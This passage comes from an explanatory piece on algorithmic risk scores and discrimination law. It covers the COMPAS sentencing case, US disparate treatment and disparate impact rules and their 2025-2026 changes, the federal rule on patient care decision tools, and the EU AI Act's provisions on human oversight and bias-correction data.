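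But the court never established how COMPAS used sex, because its maker kept the method secret. Loomis contended that the program counted being male as a cause of crime. The state replied that it scored men and women alike and then ranked each defendant against others of the same sex. These methods have opposite effects. Suppose the program's risk estimates are spread evenly between 20 and 80 percent for men and between 10 and 60 percent for women. If it ranks people within their own sex on a scale of 1 to 10, an estimate of 48 percent earns a man a 5 and a woman an 8. A judge who reads an 8 the same way for everyone will overestimate women's risk, which is the error the court thought using sex would prevent. If the state described the method correctly, the court's argument about accuracy supports a tool that uses sex differently from COMPAS.

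A judge can't read the number properly without knowing which method produced it. The court did require warnings. Any report that includes a COMPAS score must tell the judge:

- that the company has kept secret how the program weighs its factors;
- that the program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked it against people in Wisconsin;
- that some studies have asked whether such scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk;
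- that courts must keep checking and updating these tools as populations change.

The court added that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the warnings must be in writing. None of the warnings explains how the program handles a defendant's sex.

The warning about minority offenders implies that their risk scores may be too high but gives no estimate of how much. A judge could ignore it or lower every Black defendant's score by whatever amount seems right. In Broward County, Black defendants rated high-risk reoffended slightly more often than white defendants with the same rating, so by that measure lowering Black defendants' scores would have made the scores less accurate. The reduction might still be justified if arrests overstate how often Black defendants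 offend, but the warning gives a judge no way to tell whether they do.

The court also limited how judges may use a score. They can't use it to set the length of a sentence or decide whether someone goes to prison, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. But they may use it to divert low-risk offenders who would otherwise go to prison. It is hard to see how a judge could do that without letting the score affect who goes to prison. The state's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of cases, but that figure doesn't specify whose cases those should be.

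Loomis argued only that the score denied him due process, the right to a fair procedure. He did not invoke the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which limits the use of accurate generalisations more strictly. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. The state had statistics on young men's drinking, but the Court held that "loose-fitting generalities" about groups could not justify the difference. A defendant who challenged a sex-based risk score on equal protection grounds might do better than Loomis.

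### American law on inputs and results

Discrimination law asks two main questions. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of their group. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that falls more heavily on one group without a good enough reason. A group-aware prediction raises the first question on its face, while a blind one raises only the second. The main rules bear on algorithms and decisions as follows:

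| Rule | The algorithm's inputs | The resulting decisions |
|---|---|---|
| US bans on disparate treatment | Open use of race or sex is legally risky | Apply equally to a person who adjusts a score by group |
| Disparate impact in US employment law | No direct limit | The employer must justify a practice that screens out one group more |
| US ban on adjusting employment test scores | No changes to scores or cutoffs by group | No direct limit |
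| US rule on patient care tools | Hospitals must look for tools that use race, sex or age | Hospitals must try to reduce discrimination from those tools |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | No direct limit | A person must be able to override the system |
| EU AI Act, sensitive data | Developers may use such data to find and correct bias | No direct limit |

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in any programme that takes federal money, which includes most hospitals and universities. The statute itself forbids only intentional discrimination, as the Supreme Court said in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), quoted in a Federal Register notice (2026). For decades, federal agencies also banned disparate impact through their own regulations, but they are now withdrawing those bans. An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy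 to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", and the Justice Department cited the order that December in the Federal Register rule repealing its own provisions.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) followed in July 2026. LeadingAge (2026) reported that the department's rule took effect immediately, without the usual public comment period. HHS argued that the old provisions had pushed institutions towards racial balancing. It will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional.

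For a hospital choosing a formula, this shifts the legal risk towards the inputs. Any investigator can see a race term in the formula. A race-free formula that serves one group worse now creates a problem under Title VI only if someone can show intent. The law still forbids a doctor from treating Black patients worse than white patients with the same result from the formula, but an investigator has to prove it from the doctor's decisions. Comparisons of matched patients would be good evidence, but they require someone to record race.

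The disparate-impact rule is still in Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers jobs. Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute, though it can stop agencies from enforcing the rule and leave workers to bring their own cases. The same 1991 law also makes it illegal to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

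An American employer would therefore take a serious legal risk by giving the hiring manager from the earlier examples a sex-aware prediction, even if it made his decisions more equal and more accurate. Statistical accuracy is no defence under *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), in which an employer required women to pay almost 15 percent more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted this fact but still ruled against the employer, because the law protects individuals and many women die younger than many men.

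It is just as illegal for the manager to act on his own belief that women outscore men by 10 points, but this is harder to police because the belief appears in no code or document. The employer can lawfully hide applicants' sex from him, or test him with files that differ only in the applicant's name. Both approaches regulate his decision without using sex in the prediction. Banks are in much the same position under American lending rules.

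### The federal rule on patient care tools

One American rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, addresses advice directly. It implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 and covers simple formulas as well as AI. Health programmes must not discriminate through such tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each one.

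The rule does not ban race as an input, so a hospital could keep a race term that it can justify. HHS guidance lets hospitals choose how to check whether a tool uses race. The rule also covers "the tool's use" as well as its formula, which could include how doctors respond to the score. A hospital that wanted to check this would compare how its doctors respond to the same score in patients from different groups.

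However, the duties to search and to reduce risk apply only to tools that use a group trait, such as race or sex, as an input. The algorithm behind the academic hospital's care programme didn't use race, so only the general ban would cover its unequal results. A hospital that drops race from a formula therefore no longer has those specific duties for that formula, even if the doctors who read its results still treat patients unequally.

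The rule has so far survived the changes of 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation, but LeadingAge (2026) describes those parts as concerning gender identity. It is now less clear what counts as discrimination under the rule. Section 1557's ban on race discrimination comes from Title VI, so a hospital might now argue that it does not have to correct a tool if the tool's unequal effects were unintended.

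### Human oversight in Europe

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* points out that some European legal rules explicitly treat fully automated decisions differently from partly automated ones, where an algorithm assists a person. The SCHUFA ruling narrowed this difference.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further and requires a person to be involved. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and helping judges. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

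European data protection law restricts the use of information about race, health and several other characteristics, though not sex. Article 10 of the EU AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use this restricted data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This permission covers work on the algorithm and doesn't by itself allow a bank to use an applicant's race in its routine predictions.

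In 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. That would make it easier for a bank or an employer to check its own decisions for unequal responses to the score. The proposal was part of a package of amendments that became law in July 2026. The package also postponed the duties on high-risk systems, some until December 2027 and the rest until August 2028, according to the National Law Review, so Article 14 does not yet bind anyone.

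Article 14 will guard mainly against people trusting a machine too much. But the sentencing and bail studies found that judges overrode lenient advice more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The article protects the power these judges used. To detect the disparity, a court would have to record each defendant's race, the advice and the decision, then compare override rates by race.
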